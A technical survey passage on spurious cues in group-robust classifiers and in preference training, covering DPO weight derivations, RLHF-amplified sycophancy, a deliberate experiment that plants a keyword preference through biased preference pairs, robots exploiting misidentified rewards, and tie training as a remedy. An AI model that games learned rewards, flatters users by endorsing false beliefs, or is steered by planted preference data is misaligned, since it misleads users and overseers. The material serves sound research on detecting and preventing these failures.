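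An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Image networks often recognise objects by texture where people would use shape. Refitting only the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### Inferring the groups from a model's errors

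If a model relies on the background, it will tend to misclassify the images in which the background is misleading. Its errors can therefore stand in for group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a first model in the ordinary way but stop early, because a fully trained network would fit all the training images and leave no errors to use. They collect the misclassified training examples in an error set $E$. Then they train a second model from the start, with each of those examples counting $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ times:

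$$\min_\theta \left( \lambda_{\mathrm{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x,y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x,y) \right)$$

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. They made up 19% of the set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. Most of the set came from other groups, but some of those images helped. Removing the waterbirds on water lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class and those on water also benefit from extra weight. Swapping each image in the error set for a random one from the same group hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the mix of groups mattered rather than the particular images.

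Automatic feature reweighting combines this idea with last-layer retraining. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network fully on 80% of the training data and run it on the other 20%. It has not seen those images before, so it still makes errors on them, and there is no need to stop training early. With $\hat p_i$ for the probability that the network gives to the correct label, each held-out image receives the weight

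$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out images in that class. The constant $\gamma$ controls how much the errors count. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an image that the network gives a 5% chance of its correct label weighs about 52 times as much as one at 95%, if both are in the same class. The last layer is then the only part that changes, with parameters $\phi$ that start from their old values $\hat\phi$:

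$$\min_\phi\ \sum_i \mu_i\, \ell(\phi; x_i, y_i) + \lambda \lVert \phi - \hat\phi \rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the new layer close to the old one, so that fitting the exceptions does not make the model worse on everything else. Training took an average of 6% longer than ordinary training, whereas Just Train Twice took about three times as long.

At $\gamma = 4.4$ on Waterbirds, the four groups had total weights of 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%, which is fairly close to balanced. No value of $\gamma$ achieved this on CelebA. Blond women, the second-worst group, outnumber blond men 14 to 1 in that dataset, so they received most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to find the best weighting from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but this didn't balance the groups either. When they set the weights using the true group labels, refitting the last layer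 reached 86% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 82% for their method.

Like EIIL, both methods assume that the first model relies on the spurious cue, and they can do harm if it relies on the core feature instead.

### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table gives worst-group accuracy as reported in the papers. All the networks are pretrained ResNet-50s, and the figures date from 2019 to 2023.

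| Method | Group labels used to fit the model | Waterbirds | CelebA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Reweighting by group | All training images | 88.0% | 83.3% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Subsampling by group | All training images | 89.1% | 85.6% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Group DRO | All training images | 91.4% | 88.9% | Sagawa and colleagues |
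| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | 92.9% | 88.3% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | None | 86.7% | 81.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| Automatic feature reweighting | None | 90.4% | 82.0% | Qiu and colleagues |

Differences of a point or two mean little, because the papers tuned their models differently. Results for ordinary training alone range from 60.0% to 74.9% on Waterbirds. The gap between ordinary training and every other method is much larger, especially on CelebA. Group labels also help more on CelebA, where the two methods that infer the groups trail group DRO by about seven points.

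The gains come with lower average accuracy, which the papers weight by each group's share of the training data. Ordinary training averages 98.1% on Waterbirds and 95.3% on CelebA. The averages reported for the robust methods are between 93% and 95% on Waterbirds and between 88% and 93% on CelebA. Some loss is expected, because the cue is usually right in the training data and a model that ignores it gives up useful information.

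Newer results on these benchmarks are similar. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) measured 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA for group DRO, and 90.8% and 90.4% for their own method.

### When a group's own makeup changes

Group DRO protects against changes in how common each group is, but it assumes that a group's training examples resemble those the model is later used on. That is a strong assumption when the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land. Jo and colleagues tested it with a version of CelebA in which the smallest group, blond men, never wore glasses in the training set and always wore them in the test set.

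| Method | Original CelebA, worst group | Shifted CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| Last-layer retraining (refitted on training images) | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Progressive data expansion | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Hierarchical ambiguity sets | 90.4% | 72.1% |

Progressive data expansion, which starts from a balanced set and gradually adds to it, had the best score on the original test and lost about 35 points on the shifted one. All four methods had the correct group labels, but those labels recorded only hair colour and gender.

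The last row is the researchers' own method. An ambiguity set is the collection of possible test distributions that training should guard against. For group DRO, it contains every mixture of the existing groups. Jo and colleagues add a second level, in which the examples within each group may also change. In practice, the algorithm takes the features $z(x)$ of each training example and shifts them a short distance in the direction that increases the loss. It then trains on the shifted version:

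$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_g\left[\max_{\lVert z' - z(x)\rVert \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(\theta; z', y)\right]$$

The method allows a larger shift in smaller groups, because their examples are a less reliable guide to what the group looks like. In Waterbirds, the limit on the shift is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. The method still lost 18 points on the shifted version of CelebA, so it only partly solves the problem.

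The effect on Waterbirds was much smaller. When the researchers limited the waterbirds on land to waterfowl in training and to seabirds in testing, group DRO scored 91.7%, slightly more than on the original data. They attribute the increase to three landbird species that the original dataset mislabels as waterbirds. With those labels corrected, group DRO scored 94.1% on the unshifted data, so the shift lowered its score by only two or three points.

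### Why choosing the settings takes group labels

Just Train Twice and automatic feature reweighting don't use group labels to fit the model, but researchers still have to choose the number of training passes, the strength of the penalties and the extra weight for errors. In the papers, they tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels for that set. Liu and colleagues also tested choosing the combination by average accuracy instead.

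| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |

Without group labels for tuning, both methods did worse than ordinary training with settings tuned for the worst group, for which Liu and colleagues report 72.6% and 47.2%. Tuning for average accuracy tends to favour weaker penalties and longer training, which let the network fit the exceptions one by one. It also favours models that use the cue, because the cue is usually right. Idrissi and colleagues likewise concluded that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them.

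Labelled validation data also provides some protection if the first model's errors are misleading. Just Train Twice becomes ordinary training when $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ is set to 1, so a developer who can measure worst-group accuracy can compare the two and see when the extra weight does harm. The validation set can be much smaller than the training set, but whoever labels it has to know what the cue is. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should also use them to fit the model, as their own method does.

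Worst-class accuracy is a possible substitute for worst-group accuracy and requires only the ordinary class labels. LaBonte and colleagues used it to choose between ways of balancing the classes, and on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments the choice was the same as with worst-group accuracy. However, they compared only a few related techniques, none of which used group labels in training. Worst-class accuracy could still fail to reveal that a model relies on a cue if exceptions to the cue are too rare to affect the accuracy of a whole class.

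## Why does ordinary preference training learn spurious cues?

Unlike the labels in Waterbirds, comparisons between chatbot answers depend on the annotator's taste. An annotator may choose an answer because it is longer, so the labels themselves reward the spurious cue. But even if every annotator judges purely on quality, the model may still learn to favour length because the better answers in the dataset tend to be longer. Clearer instructions can correct biased choices, but they don't help in the second case, where the choices are already right.

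### Annotators who reward the cue

In *JudgmentBench*, one of the most direct tests of length as a cue, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to compare answers to 30 legal tasks. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers at three levels of quality. The better answer was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and the attorneys chose it 66.9% of the time.

To separate length from quality, the researchers kept the excellent answer from some of these pairs and generated a longer version of the weaker one. The new version exceeded the excellent answer by about as many words as the old version had fallen short of it. Twelve of the original attorneys made 300 judgements on the new pairs. They chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original pairs.

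If the change reversed only the effect of length, the two figures can be split into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that does not:

$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L, \qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L$$

This gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so about two thirds of the excellent answers' advantage was associated with length. That may not all be bias, since a longer legal analysis can cover more issues and the extra words may have improved the weaker answers. Attorneys also seemed to respond more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, they chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the length gap was in the smallest quarter and 65.7% when it was in the largest.

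Ordinary preference data can show a much weaker pattern. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the data, so even a small difference may be harmful.

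How much people value length also depends on the conversation. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the weight of length in people's ratings rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and by 1.68 points in conversations about controversial topics. Some of this variation is reasonable, since a long question may need a long answer. The same study found that features missing from its survey of people's priorities explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as seven text measures. Asking annotators what they value is therefore unlikely to reveal every feature they reward.

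Agreement with the user is another cue that people reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* gathers evidence that whether a response "matches user's beliefs" is among the most predictive features of human preference. Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong, so *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the prompt conveys.

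The evidence on assertive tone is less direct, because it mostly concerns trust in a single answer rather than a choice between two. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) summarises earlier research as finding that confident wording, such as "definitely", raises trust even in wrong answers, while hedges such as "might" lower it. For an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People then accepted 34% of the wrong turns, down from 59%, while their acceptance of correct turns barely changed. These hedges helped people, but a reward model that learned to score assertive answers higher would train a chatbot to hedge less.

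### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Once a reward model favours a cue, training the language model against it can make the cue far more common than it was in the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens for sycophancy. Suppose that a model endorses a user's false belief with probability $p$ before training. Let $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ be the average reward of its endorsing responses and $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ that of its other responses. If training is mild, the change in $p$ is approximately

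$$\Delta p \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\, p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty strength from the DPO formula. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward gap of 0.4, a model that agrees half of the time will agree about 10 percentage points more often after training. A model that agrees only 5% of the time will move by about 2 points, because it produces few sycophantic responses for training to reinforce.

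Under stronger optimisation, average rewards are no longer enough to predict whether sycophancy will increase. The ideal policy weights responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a few sycophantic responses with very high rewards can make sycophancy more common even if corrections score better on average. Optimisation can only amplify a preference already in the reward, and Shapira and colleagues trace that preference to a bias in the annotators' choices. Reward gaps favouring sycophancy were common in their experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

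However, reward models do not always match the preferences of the people they are meant to imitate. In one comparison from Bharadwaj and colleagues, human evaluators preferred an answer with specific technical details, while the preference models picked a vague answer that listed broad topics. So a model can favour a cue that people would reject if they judged it directly.

### When the choices are right

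In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately produced this situation. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer prompts containing the words "can you" either well, mentioning "AI", or poorly, without mentioning it. GPT-4.1 stood in for human annotators and ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers then paired the highest-ranked answer to each prompt with the lowest.

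When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet only the chosen answer contained the keyword in 41.21% of the preference pairs (roughly 2,110), while only the rejected answer contained it in 0.12% (roughly six). Human annotators who followed the same procedure produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% to 1.31%.

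A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices scored the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content. Training the language model with either DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the share of its responses containing "AI" from 19.4% to nearly 100%. GPT-4.1's choices were sensible, but they were also consistent with a preference for the keyword.

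The effect depended on whether answers with the keyword were better. When they were only slightly better, selecting the highest-scoring of 16 responses still raised the keyword's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%. When answers with and without it were equally good, the frequency did not rise. Hahm and colleagues also mixed the biased pairs into ordinary preference data, and a 5% share was enough to make the keyword more frequent. They leave open whether ordinary training would produce such a model without anyone intending it.

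### The weights that DPO learns

Moya and colleagues derive a formula for how much weight DPO gives to a cue. As in their simplified model from earlier, a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Write $\Delta\phi$ for the winner's features minus the loser's, and $\tilde\theta$ for the change in the weights since training began. The loss is

$$L(\tilde\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top \Delta\phi\right)\right]$$

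and its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)\right)\Delta\phi\right]$$

Before the first step, all margins are zero, so every pair's contribution to the gradient is scaled by one half. The gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$, where $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$ is the average feature difference between winners and losers. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so a feature that winners have more of on average immediately gains weight, regardless of why they have more of it.

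As the margins grow, pairs that the model already gets right count for less. For small margins, the logistic function is close to the straight line $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$, with an error below 0.02 for margins of up to 1. Substituting the line gives

$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma\tilde\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top\right]$$

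The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the second moments, which are the average products of the feature differences. Its diagonal records how much each feature varies between the two responses, and the other entries record how far the features vary together. Training settles where the gradient is zero:

$$\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

The formula also covers an ordinary linear reward model, for which $\beta$ is 1 and the starting weights are zero.

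### An example with two features

Take one core feature, accuracy, and one spurious cue, length. Measure both so that their squared differences average 1, and let the product of the two differences average 0.6, which means that the more accurate response is usually also longer. Winners lead losers by an average of 0.5 in accuracy and 0.4 in length. Then

$$\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0.4\end{pmatrix} = \frac{2}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix}0.41\\ 0.16\end{pmatrix}$$

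The model gives length about 38% as much weight as accuracy. A response that is one unit less accurate can therefore score higher if it is more than 2.6 units longer.

Moya and colleagues split the weight on the cue into two channels. With $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ for the average lead in the core feature and in the cue, and $\rho$ for the cross-moment of 0.6, the split in this example is

$$\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\left[\frac{\mu_s}{1-\rho^2} - \frac{\rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\left[0.625 - 0.469\right]$$

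The positive term, mean bias, appears whenever winners have more of the cue on average, even if the cue is unrelated to the core feature. The negative term, correlation leakage, appears whenever the cue and the core feature vary together, even if winners and losers average the same amount of the cue.

A positive correlation between accuracy and length lowers the weight on length here, although the name "leakage" suggests that length would take some of the credit for accuracy. If winners and losers had the same average length, the weight on length would be −0.47 times $2/\beta$, and the model would penalise long answers. Winners are more accurate and accurate answers tend to be longer, so winners ought to be longer too. If they are not, length must have counted against them.

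### The case in which the cue gets no weight

Moya and colleagues show in their main theorem that if winners and losers differ in the cue on average, or if the cue varies together with the core features, the learned weight on the cue is "generically" not zero. Here "generically" means that the weight can be zero only if mean bias and leakage cancel exactly, which would have probability zero if the averages were picked at random. In the example, the two cancel only if winners lead by exactly $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ in length.

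Preference data is not picked at random, however, and a standard assumption about annotators leads to exactly this value. Suppose that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend on accuracy alone. Put the two responses in random order, and let $d_c$ and $d_s$ be the differences in accuracy and length between the first and the second. The annotator chooses the first with probability $\sigma(w d_c)$, where $w$ is the true weight on accuracy. For small differences, the straight-line approximation gives

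$$\mu_c \approx \frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[d_c^2] = \frac{w}{2}, \qquad \mu_s \approx \frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[d_c d_s] = 0.6\,\frac{w}{2}$$

The lead in length is 0.6 times the lead in accuracy, so winners that lead by 0.5 in accuracy lead by 0.3 in length. Both channels then equal 0.469 and cancel. The learned weight is $1/\beta$ for accuracy and zero for length.

The conclusion does not depend on the approximation. DPO fits the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. With unlimited data, the best weights are those that reproduce the annotators' true probabilities, which here depend only on accuracy. The conclusion does require a well-specified model, meaning that some setting of its weights reproduces these probabilities exactly. It also requires that no feature be a perfect copy of the others, or several settings would do equally well.

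A correlation between length and quality is therefore not enough to make preference training reward length. If people's preferences have the invariance that Moya and colleagues assume, and also follow Bradley-Terry in the core features that the model sees, the exceptional case applies. The theorem is still correct, since it takes the averages as given and doesn't require Bradley-Terry. But it doesn't determine whether a particular dataset is an exception, which depends on how the comparisons were produced and how the model learned from them.

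### What keeps weight on the cue

In the two-feature example, winners led by 0.4 in length, which is 0.1 more than their accuracy could explain. That excess accounts for the whole weight on length, since $0.1/0.64 = 0.16$. Annotators who prefer long answers would produce such an excess, and so could the way developers build the pairs.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines pairs in which the chosen response comes from one model and the rejected response from another. A simple classifier that saw only formatting features of answers to maths problems, such as bold text and headings, ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time in one dataset and 100% in another, where guessing would get 50%. Formatting in such data indicates which model wrote a response, and so whether it was chosen, even when the two responses are equally good.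 A model trained to predict which response was chosen can therefore improve its predictions by using formatting.

A reward model can also learn spurious cues because it lacks a core feature. If annotators check the facts in an answer but the model can't, it will predict their choices best by relying on whatever accompanies correct facts, including length. The model is then misspecified, even though the annotators' choices depend only on quality.

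Labels without any noise can also cause trouble, which is less obvious. Suppose that annotators always choose the better response, and that the data contains two kinds of pair:

- In close calls, the winner leads by 0.2 in quality and by 1 in length.
- In clear cases, the winner leads by 1 in quality but trails by 1 in length.

Quality alone predicts every winner, but it takes a weight of 5 on quality to give each pair a margin of at least 1. Weights of only 1.67 on quality and 0.67 on length achieve the same margins. When some setting of the weights gets every training pair right, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow, and gradient descent tends towards the solution that achieves its margins with the smallest weights, which here uses length. If the winners instead followed a Bradley-Terry model with a true weight of 1 on quality, the better response would win only about 55% of the close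 calls, and the frequent upsets would teach the model not to give those pairs a large margin.

Regularisation can restore weight on the cue even with Bradley-Terry labels, because a penalty on squared weights is smaller when weight is spread over two correlated features than when it is all on one. In the earlier case where the channels cancel, the leads are 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for length. Adding a penalty that increases each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ from 1 to 2 changes the weights, in units of $2/\beta$, from 0.5 for accuracy and zero for length to 0.23 and 0.08.

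Stopping training early has the same effect. The first step raises the two weights in proportion to the average leads, so the weight on length starts at 60% of the weight on accuracy. In the linear approximation with small steps, the weight on length peaks at about 0.12, when the weight on accuracy is 0.30, and then falls towards zero. A developer who stops near that peak gets a model that rewards length, although more training would eventually have removed that weight.

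### How the labels arose in the experiments

These conditions help interpret the experiments of Moya and colleagues, which range from linear models to a small language model. They found that the models relied on the cue in every experiment, but they generated the labels in different ways.

| Experiment | Basis of the labels | What could keep weight on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, main dataset | Bradley-Terry on core features and cues | The simulated annotators reward the cue |
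| Linear model, path of the weights during training | Bradley-Terry on core features alone | Training may have ended too soon |
| Linear model, accuracy by amount of data | Bradley-Terry on core features alone | A penalty and a limit on the size of the weights |
| Reward model with five items | Bradley-Terry on core features alone | The cue never varies separately from one core feature |
| Neural network | Bradley-Terry on a hidden quality score | A cue tracks the hidden score better than the core features do |
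| Language model choosing hotels | The hotel with the higher utility always wins | Noiseless labels, and cues computed from the utility |

The second row is the closest to the exceptional case. The weight on the cues overshot and then drifted down, as the cancellation predicts, but was still above the predicted level after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to margins that had grown too large for the linear approximation. Unfinished training could also explain it.

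In the third experiment, accuracy settled just below 50% after the cues changed sign, even with 50,000 training pairs. The penalty and the size limit can explain some reliance on the cues, but by the linear formula they can give a cue at most 0.75 times the weight of its core feature, which would keep accuracy above 50%. The published settings therefore don't fully explain the result.

The five-item experiment used three kinds of strict comparison. In one, the second core feature and the cue always differed together, and in the other two neither differed. The data therefore determined only the sum of their weights, which was 0.1. Training that starts from zero would give each a weight of 0.05, and more comparisons of the same kinds would not change this split.

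In the neural network experiment, each response has a quality score that the network never sees. The ten core features are readings of this score with a noise level of 1.0, so averaging them still leaves an error of about 0.32. One cue follows the score at a strength of 6.0 with noise of 0.15, which corresponds to an error of only about 0.025. The network therefore has to use the cue to predict the choices as well as possible. D'Amour and colleagues described this structural conflict for ordinary classifiers.

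In the hotel experiment, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 comparisons between descriptions of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined each hotel's utility. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and similar details did not affect utility, but the researchers calculated them from it, so better hotels had newer buildings and larger lobbies. The model picked the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data. Its accuracy fell to 74% when these details were unrelated to utility and to 64% when the correlation was reversed.

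Conditions like those in the experiments also occur in practice, where annotators reward some cues, reward models miss some core features, and developers often train for only one or two passes over the data. But the experiments do not establish that preference training relies on every feature that correlates with quality.

### Why more comparisons of the same kind do not help

Once the best fit to the training distribution gives weight to a cue, collecting more data from that distribution won't remove it. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to people's choices in use. Write $\hat\theta$ for the weights learned from $n$ comparisons, $\theta_{\text{train}}$ for the weights that unlimited training data would give, and $\theta_Q^\star$ for the best weights for the data in use. Moya and colleagues divide the model's shortfall into two parts:

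$$J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

The estimation part comes from having a limited sample. Apart from a small remainder due to regularisation, its bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many comparisons make it about ten times smaller. The shift part depends on the gap between what is best for the training data and what is best in use. It does not contain $n$, so Moya and colleagues call it irreducible.

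The weight on a cue does no damage while the cue keeps its relationship to quality. If the core features stay as they were and the average lead in the cue changes from $\mu_s^{(P)}$ in training to $\mu_s^{(Q)}$ in use, the objective changes by about

$$J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_P(\theta_{\text{train}}) \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\left(\mu_s^{(Q)} - \mu_s^{(P)}\right)$$

In the two-feature example with weights of 0.41 and 0.16, the average margin in training is 0.53. If better answers become shorter, so that their lead of 0.4 in length becomes a deficit of 0.4, the margin falls to 0.28. The cue still does harm when the average lead is zero, because differences in length add noise to every comparison.

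To test the effect of more data, Moya and colleagues trained the neural network on between 2,000 and 128,000 strict pairs and then reversed the relationship between the cues and quality. Accuracy was about 25% at every training set size, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The theory predicts this result when the cues are more informative than the core features in training, as they were here. The researchers propose adding ties to reduce the reliance on the cues.

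### Accurate rewards and failing robots

The shift can also come from the training process, because a model trained to maximise reward may move into situations that the comparisons never covered. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this with simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They used each task's true reward to compute preferences between recorded movements, so the preferences contained no human bias. They then fitted a small neural network to 52,326 comparisons per task and trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

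| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

In all three tasks, the failing robot scored higher on the learned reward than the robot trained on the true reward did, so the failures did not come from poor optimisation. In the reaching task, for example, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4.

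In the recorded movements for the reaching task, faster joint rotation was weakly correlated with high reward. The learned reward gave speed a small positive weight, which hardly affected the reward's accuracy on similar movements. But the robot could move its joints far faster than in any recording, so it folded its arm and spun. Removing joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs drastically improved the robot's performance.

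The robot failed at feeding because the reward model learned the wrong rule for using a relevant feature, the spoon's position. Nearly all the recorded movements approached the person's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in one direction almost always brought it closer. The learned reward favoured a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a smaller distance, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the reward had to depend on the spoon's position.

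In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues also removed the food from the reward model's inputs but kept the spoon. Success fell from 97% to 4%. A robot with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the missing core feature had damaged the reward model rather than the robot's ability to do the task.

Noisy choices also made the robots behave worse, even when the noise was of the Bradley-Terry kind, which helps to identify the right weights when data is unlimited and the model is well specified. With a limited set of recordings, noise can make accidental correlations look meaningful. Accuracy on new comparisons did little to reveal the problem. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%, because the validation and training comparisons came from the same kinds of movement.

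## How can comparisons state that a cue should not matter?

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change how much weight a model gives a cue. A developer who wants a model to ignore length needs comparisons that separate length from quality, which counterexample pairs and ties can both do. An example of a counterexample pair is a correct two-line answer that beats a wrong answer filling a page. Two answers can tie when the longer one makes the same points as the shorter one.

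### What each comparison rules out

Take the model with two features again. Write $w_a$ and $w_l$ for its weights on accuracy and length, and suppose that the winner of a counterexample pair is one unit more accurate and two units shorter than the loser. The model ranks this pair correctly if

$$w_a - 2w_l > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w_l < \tfrac{1}{2}w_a$$

This puts an upper limit on the weight for length but no lower limit. The weights from the earlier example, 0.41 for accuracy and 0.16 for length, satisfy it, so the model gets the pair right while still rewarding length. A model that strongly penalised length would also get it right. A second strict pair, whose winner is one unit more accurate and two units longer, adds a lower limit of $-\tfrac{1}{2}w_a$. Tightening the limits requires pairs with a smaller gap in accuracy or a larger gap in length. If the accuracy gap in both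 pairs is 0.1 instead of 1, the weight on length must be between −5% and 5% of the weight on accuracy.

If two responses are equally accurate but differ by two units in length, a tie between them requires $2w_l = 0$, so the weight on length must be zero. A strict pair confines the weights to one side of a line, while a tie confines them to the line itself and so removes one direction in which they could vary. With several cues, one tie isn't enough to make every cue's weight zero. If one response is two units longer and has one more unit of headings, the weights on length and headings can satisfy the tie by cancelling out, so more ties are needed that combine the cues in different ways.

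This argument treats each label as a statement about which score is higher, but repeated choices can reveal more. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people who compare two equally good responses choose each half the time, so an even split among strict choices gives the same information as a tie.

### Tie training, step by step

Moya and colleagues turn this into a method called tie training. A developer first collects pairs of equally good responses that differ in their cues. Annotators can provide these pairs if the form has an "equally good" option, or the developer can alter a known cue in an existing response. The developer then picks a winner for each pair at random, or enters the pair twice, once with each response as the winner, mixes the tied pairs with the ordinary strict ones, and runs DPO without changing its loss.

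It may seem strange to train on random labels. They work because the loss punishes a confident mistake more than it rewards a confident success. Let $d$ be the difference in cues between the two responses, and let $\tilde\theta_s$ be the weights that DPO has added to the cues. The core features cancel, so the margin is $m = \beta\,\tilde\theta_s^\top d$, and the loss averaged over the two possible labels is

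$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\right]$$

A model with a margin of 2 in favour of the longer response has a loss of 0.13 when the random label matches its preference and 2.13 when it doesn't. The average is 1.13, compared with 0.69 for an indifferent model, whose loss is the same for either label.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, give the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights on the cues:

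$$\nabla_{\theta_s}\ell = \frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0. At a margin of 2, a label that contradicts the cue pushes the weight down with a strength of 0.88, while a label that agrees pushes it up with a strength of 0.12. Half the difference is 0.38, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(1)$. As the weight shrinks, so do the margin and the push, until all three reach zero. If the weight on a single cue went below zero, the gradient would change sign and push it back up. The weights on the core features never get a direct push, because the two responses don't differ in those features.

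This works only if the labels are balanced. If the longer response always won, the pushes would no longer cancel at zero, and the model would learn to favour length.

DPO scores a response by how far its probability has moved from the reference model's, so a zero difference between two responses' scores means that the ratio of their probabilities hasn't changed. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that an ideal DPO policy preserves this ratio when people would split evenly between the two responses. Ties can therefore stop preference training from adding a bias towards long answers, but they don't remove one that the model already had. A separately fitted reward model has no reference model, so ties push its two scores towards equality.

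### The two-feature example with ties

In the earlier example, strict pairs gave weights of 0.41 for accuracy and 0.16 for length, in units of $2/\beta$. Now let ties make up 25% of the training data, and let their differences in length have an average square of 1, as in the strict pairs. With $\alpha$ for the share of strict pairs, Moya and colleagues show that training settles at

$$\tilde\theta^\star_{\text{mix}} = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\left[\alpha\Sigma + (1-\alpha)\Sigma^{\text{tie}}\right]^{-1}\mu$$

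The ties add nothing to $\mu$, the average lead of winners over losers, because their labels are random. They add to the second moments only in the entry for length:

$$\tilde\theta^\star_{\text{mix}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.45\\ 0.45 & 0.75+0.25\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.375\\ 0.3\end{pmatrix} = \frac{2}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix}0.44\\ 0.10\end{pmatrix}$$

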